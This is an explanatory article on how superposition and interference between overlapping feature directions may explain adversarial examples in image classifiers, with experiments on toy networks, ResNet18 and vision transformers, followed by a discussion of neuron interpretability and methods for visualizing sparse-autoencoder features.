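A layer with 100 neurons produces a list of 100 activations, which we can treat as a point in a 100-dimensional space. Suppose that each feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", corresponds to a direction v of length 1 in this space. The layer's activations h are then the sum of all these directions, each multiplied by the strength a of its feature in the image. To find out how strongly feature j is present, the next layer can multiply h by vⱼ entry by entry and add up the results. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write this readout as

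readout of j = aⱼ + sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (overlap of vᵢ with vⱼ).

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A 100-dimensional layer has room for at most 100 directions that are all at right angles to each other, so if it represents more than 100 features, some of them must overlap. The sum in the formula is the resulting interference, which is usually small because most features are absent from any one photograph. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove what remains.

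Suppose a layer represents 400 features in 100 dimensions. "Wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with 150 other features, by −0.1 with another 150, and not at all with the rest. The layer detects a wheel when the readout exceeds 0.5. A photograph without a wheel contains six of the overlapping features at a strength of 1, four with positive overlap and two with negative. The readout is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the layer detects no wheel. An attacker then raises all 150 features with positive overlap by 0.05. This adds 150 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.75, which brings the readout to 0.95, and the layer falsely detects a wheel.

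The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account of adversarial examples, with features in place of pixels, and the result again depends on how one measures the change. If the attacker can move every feature up or down by 0.05, the readout for "wheel" can change by 1.55, 31 times as much as without the overlaps. If the limit is instead on the L2 norm of the change to the features, the overlaps only double the largest possible change in the readout.

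### Mixed units and noisy changes

A unit is one axis of activation space, and a feature's direction can lie at any angle to it. If the directions for "cat face" and "car front" both have an entry of 0.6 for the same unit, either feature will activate that unit. Activation maximization may then produce a cat, a car or a mixture of the two. Each picture correctly shows something that activates the unit, but the unit does not correspond to a single feature.

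However, mixed units don't prove that a network uses superposition. In a layer with two units, two features can be at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the layer's axes. Both units then respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere and don't outnumber the dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use interference to explain why adversarial changes look like noise. An attack on "wheel" slightly activates many features that share only their overlap with "wheel", and 150 faint, unrelated patterns don't form a recognizable picture. The false activations then feed into the next layer, where the attack can exploit further overlaps.

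Superposition could also explain why adversarial training makes individual units easier to interpret but lowers accuracy. If the training reduces superposition, each unit responds to fewer unrelated features, but the network has room for fewer features in total.

### Changing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis first tested the idea on networks whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x was a list of 100 features. The network compressed it into 20 dimensions and then tried to restore it:

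h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the directions of the 100 features, and Wᵀ reads the features back out. Features that often occur together interfere constantly, so the network performs best when it represents few of them. Rare features seldom occur together, so it can represent more. The researchers could therefore control superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. A learned feature has a direction of length close to 1, so the sum of the squared lengths is roughly the number of learned features. A network that has learned 60 features in 20 dimensions has three features per dimension.

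Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on inputs in which each feature was present between 10 and 100 percent of the time. They then attacked each network by changing the input by a tenth of its typical length, in a direction that increased the error in the network's reconstruction of the input. Networks with rarer features had more features per dimension and were more vulnerable. With the type of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which Gorton and Lewis do not explain.

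In the reverse experiment, training the networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. This allowed a comparison of networks on the same kind of input, whereas the first experiment had changed the test inputs along with the amount of superposition. The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their number of features per dimension, so which features overlap probably matters too.

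These networks restore lists of numbers and have no classes, so an attack on them causes a larger error, not a wrong label.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

For a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, a common convolutional network. Another group had trained versions of it on ImageNet to withstand L2 changes of 0, 1, 3 or 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so the two couldn't count the features per dimension. Instead they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a long list.

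The autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust networks more accurately when each approximation was allowed the same number of directions (8, 16 or 32). Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since the activations of a network with fewer features should be easier to approximate with a few directions.

The evidence is indirect because an autoencoder's error can fall for reasons other than reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of one, but robust training might make the activations vary in fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reproduce even if the features overlapped as much as before. The experiment also tests only whether robustness affects superposition. To show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable, they would have needed to change the superposition and then attack the network, and they had no method for doing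 that.

They also counted the autoencoder's active features. In the network's last stage, an attack with repeated gradient steps raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Part of the larger increase may have occurred because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs and needed more features to describe unfamiliar activations.

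### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues used the class directions, which are known. A classifier's last layer computes the logit of class c as the dot product of the activations h and a weight vector w_c, so w_c is the direction for that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but h has only 512 dimensions in ResNet18, so the class directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

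In the group's artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network has to compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers can recalculate the correct class after every change to the input, which avoids disputes about the true label.

If W is the matrix that compresses the input, the best L2 change for moving the answer from class A to class B is proportional to

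Wᵀ(w_B − w_A).

Under this formula, the evidence for any class i changes in proportion to the overlap of its direction with w_B minus its overlap with w_A. Suppose five classes share two dimensions, with directions spaced evenly around a circle in the order A, B, C, D, E. The best changes then have these proportions:

| Evidence for class | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes in two dimensions | −0.69 | +0.69 | +1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
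| Five classes in five dimensions, all at right angles | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only two dimensions, the most effective way to change the network's output from A to B is to raise the evidence for C and lower the evidence for E. For example, an input might have evidence of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for the others. The network correctly outputs A, whose logit leads by 0.07. Adding 0.1 for C shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.11 toward B, so the network now outputs B, although A still has the most evidence. With five dimensions, the output changes to B only when B has the most evidence, so the new output is correct.

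The group compared this formula with the changes that projected gradient descent found. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions. In a network without nonlinear functions, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, and the attack follows a closely related gradient, so the two would agree with or without superposition.

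Removing the superposition is a stronger test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed made the network steadily less robust. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

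### Why attacks might transfer

Stevinson and colleagues also trained networks from different random starting weights and tested whether attacks on one fooled another. They varied which inputs tended to be active together:

| Inputs active together | How the class directions turned out | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None more than others | Different in every network | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | Pairs at right angles, the rest free | 33% |
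| Neighbors around a circle of classes | Almost the same arrangement every time | 98% |

When evidence for two classes often occurs together, overlapping directions would often cause interference, so training tends to separate them. More constraints of this kind in the data leave fewer possible arrangements of directions. Two networks' arrangements can still differ by a rotation, but rotation doesn't change the overlaps between directions, so the best attack stays the same.

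### Attacks on vision transformers

To test the idea on photographs, the group trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they predicted the effect on each class's logit from the overlaps, then calculated the effect from the input gradients. They left out the original class and the class the attack produced, because including them would have automatically raised the correlation between the two. When an attack turned a truck into a car, for example, it also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps.

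| Data | Correlation with one dimension per five classes | Correlation with one dimension per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

For CIFAR-10, the narrowest layer has only two dimensions. This leaves few possible directions for any attack that favors the new class over the old one, so some of the high correlation follows from the geometry. The narrow layer also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 89.3 to 58.7 percent.

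Few designers would build such a layer, but a network can compress its activations without one. Stevinson and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The activations before the class scores had 384 dimensions. With weak weight decay, 29 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of their variation, and the correlation was 0.14. With strong weight decay, six dimensions accounted for the same share, and the correlation rose to 0.79.

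In the least compressed networks, the overlaps between classes explain little about the attacks. Overlaps between features in earlier layers may explain more, but the main experiments cover only the class directions. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition "a sufficient (though not necessary) condition for adversarial vulnerability". Tsipras and colleagues' classifier, which averages 10,000 weak inputs, shows why it isn't necessary. Small changes to its inputs reverse its answers, even though it computes only one weighted sum for two classes and so doesn't need to represent more features than it has dimensions.

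### Overlaps or fragile patterns?

That classifier fails because of non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues' explanation for adversarial examples. In their account, a pattern's fragility is a property of the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' explanation, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction relates to the directions that decide the class. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

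| | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Content of an adversarial change | Faint patterns that real examples of the new class share | Faint traces of many features, including unrelated ones |
| An attack transfers if | The other network uses the same patterns | The other network's features overlap in the same way |
| Same data, but more dimensions | The patterns still predict the label, so the network remains vulnerable | The network becomes harder to attack |

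Results from the artificial task favor the superposition explanation on the last two rows. All the networks in the first transfer test learned the same task from the same kind of data, but only 5 percent of attacks transferred, so learning the same features wasn't enough for attacks to transfer. However, the inputs in that task contain no fragile patterns, so it provides little evidence about how often such patterns cause errors in photographs.

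Superposition explains the shifted-label experiment less well. In that experiment, a new network trained on adversarial images learned to recognize many real photographs. If the adversarial changes were traces of unrelated features, it isn't clear why training on them would help the network recognize real objects such as frogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they didn't test this.

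Both causes may operate in the same classifier. Nakkiran's attack, which rarely fooled networks other than its target, may have exploited overlaps peculiar to that network, while ordinary attacks also use patterns that many networks share. This would fit the results on both sides, but it's a conjecture.

### Are the units really mixed?

The case for superposition in image classifiers began with units that seemed to have several meanings. One standard example, which Anthropic (2023) repeated, is a neuron in GoogLeNet (Inception v1) that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of these examples, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread them. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects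 a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, a V shape without a cat or a car should also activate it.

In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

Cammarata also retrained GoogLeNet with later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of the new version's were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely easy to interpret. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space forced networks to combine unrelated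 things in one neuron, the smallest networks should have had the most mixed neurons.

This is direct evidence about an image classifier, but it depends on judgments of what counts as easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. A neuron with an obvious theme can still be hard to predict on less extreme photographs, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' harder trials.

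Readable neurons also don't show what causes adversarial examples. Even if every neuron in a layer has a clear meaning, the 1,000 class directions of an ImageNet classifier must overlap if that layer has fewer than 1,000 dimensions. Attacking the retrained networks would help identify the cause. If superposition between neurons' features was a main cause of vulnerability and the new design has removed it, these networks should be harder to fool than the original GoogLeNet.

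Most of the other recent evidence for readable neurons comes from language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, is also for a language model, Qwen3-32B. None of these figures applies to image classifiers, whose neurons respond to pixels and often have a different design.

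### Visualizing sparse features

Many researchers who expect individual units to respond to several unrelated features now visualize the features of sparse autoencoders instead. The older visualization methods still work on these features. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used activation maximization on a feature from a ten-class ResNet18 classifier. The image began as noise, developed round shapes and ended with the dimpled texture of golf balls. When Flovik weakened the influence of a "church" feature on the class scores, the network stopped recognizing churches but recognized the other classes about as well as before.

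Because there are only ten classes, many of these features nearly coincide with a class. One feature instead responded to towers, both on churches and in old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which have other signs such as stained glass. Like the supposed V-shape neuron, this feature would look mixed to someone who read only the class names of the photographs that activate it.

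Such photographs can also mislead in other ways. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026), a model given the photographs described one feature as a bird perched on a flowering branch. The researchers then gave the image-processing part of the model a blank white picture, added the feature's direction to its activations, and prompted the language part for a description. This description mentioned only thin branches with dark berries. Because the picture was blank, things that merely tend to appear alongside the feature, such as the bird, could not enter the description through the picture.

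To test the descriptions, the group used a diffusion model to generate pictures from them and checked whether the pictures activated the feature more than random photographs did. For one model, Gemma 3, the pictures did so 67.5 percent of the time when the descriptions came from the blank picture, which removed the context, and 79.1 percent when the descriptions came from photographs with the active regions highlighted. Combining the two methods raised the figure to 83.8 percent.

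Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show a feature by strengthening or weakening it in a photograph. If z is the feature's activation in one patch of the photograph and w its direction, they replace the patch's activations h with

h + (γ − 1) · z · w.

A γ of 0 removes the feature, and a γ of 2 doubles it. Another network then turns the altered activations back into a picture. One feature was active in photographs of birds with pale tails, but it could have represented the tail's color, the tail's position or flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that it represented color.

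Gu and colleagues tested how well a language model could use such pictures to predict which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. The table gives its accuracy for features of DINOv3, a large image model:

| Evidence about the feature | North American birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating photographs and altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
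| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Altered pictures helped slightly with birds, where species differ in small details, and did not help on ImageNet. Weakly activating photographs, which provide a contrast, helped more in both cases. The altered pictures were also imperfect demonstrations. Changing a feature in a patch moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 87.0 percent for features of the whole image, which the group altered through many patch features at once. A separate network draws the pictures, so it may add details of its own, as image generators can in counterfactuals.

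Researchers also lack a reliable way to measure whether such features are clearer than units. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of three image models for three sets of photographs. The autoencoders all reproduced the activations well, but the usual measures of interpretability mostly differed on which had the clearest features. One measure scores the similarity of the images that activate a feature. Another uses a language model to describe the feature and then predict its activations from the description. These two measures were not strongly correlated.

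The group checked the language model's predictions against those of 16 people and found a correlation of 0.62. That comparison covered only 14 images and two features, "branches" and "water", so the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.87.
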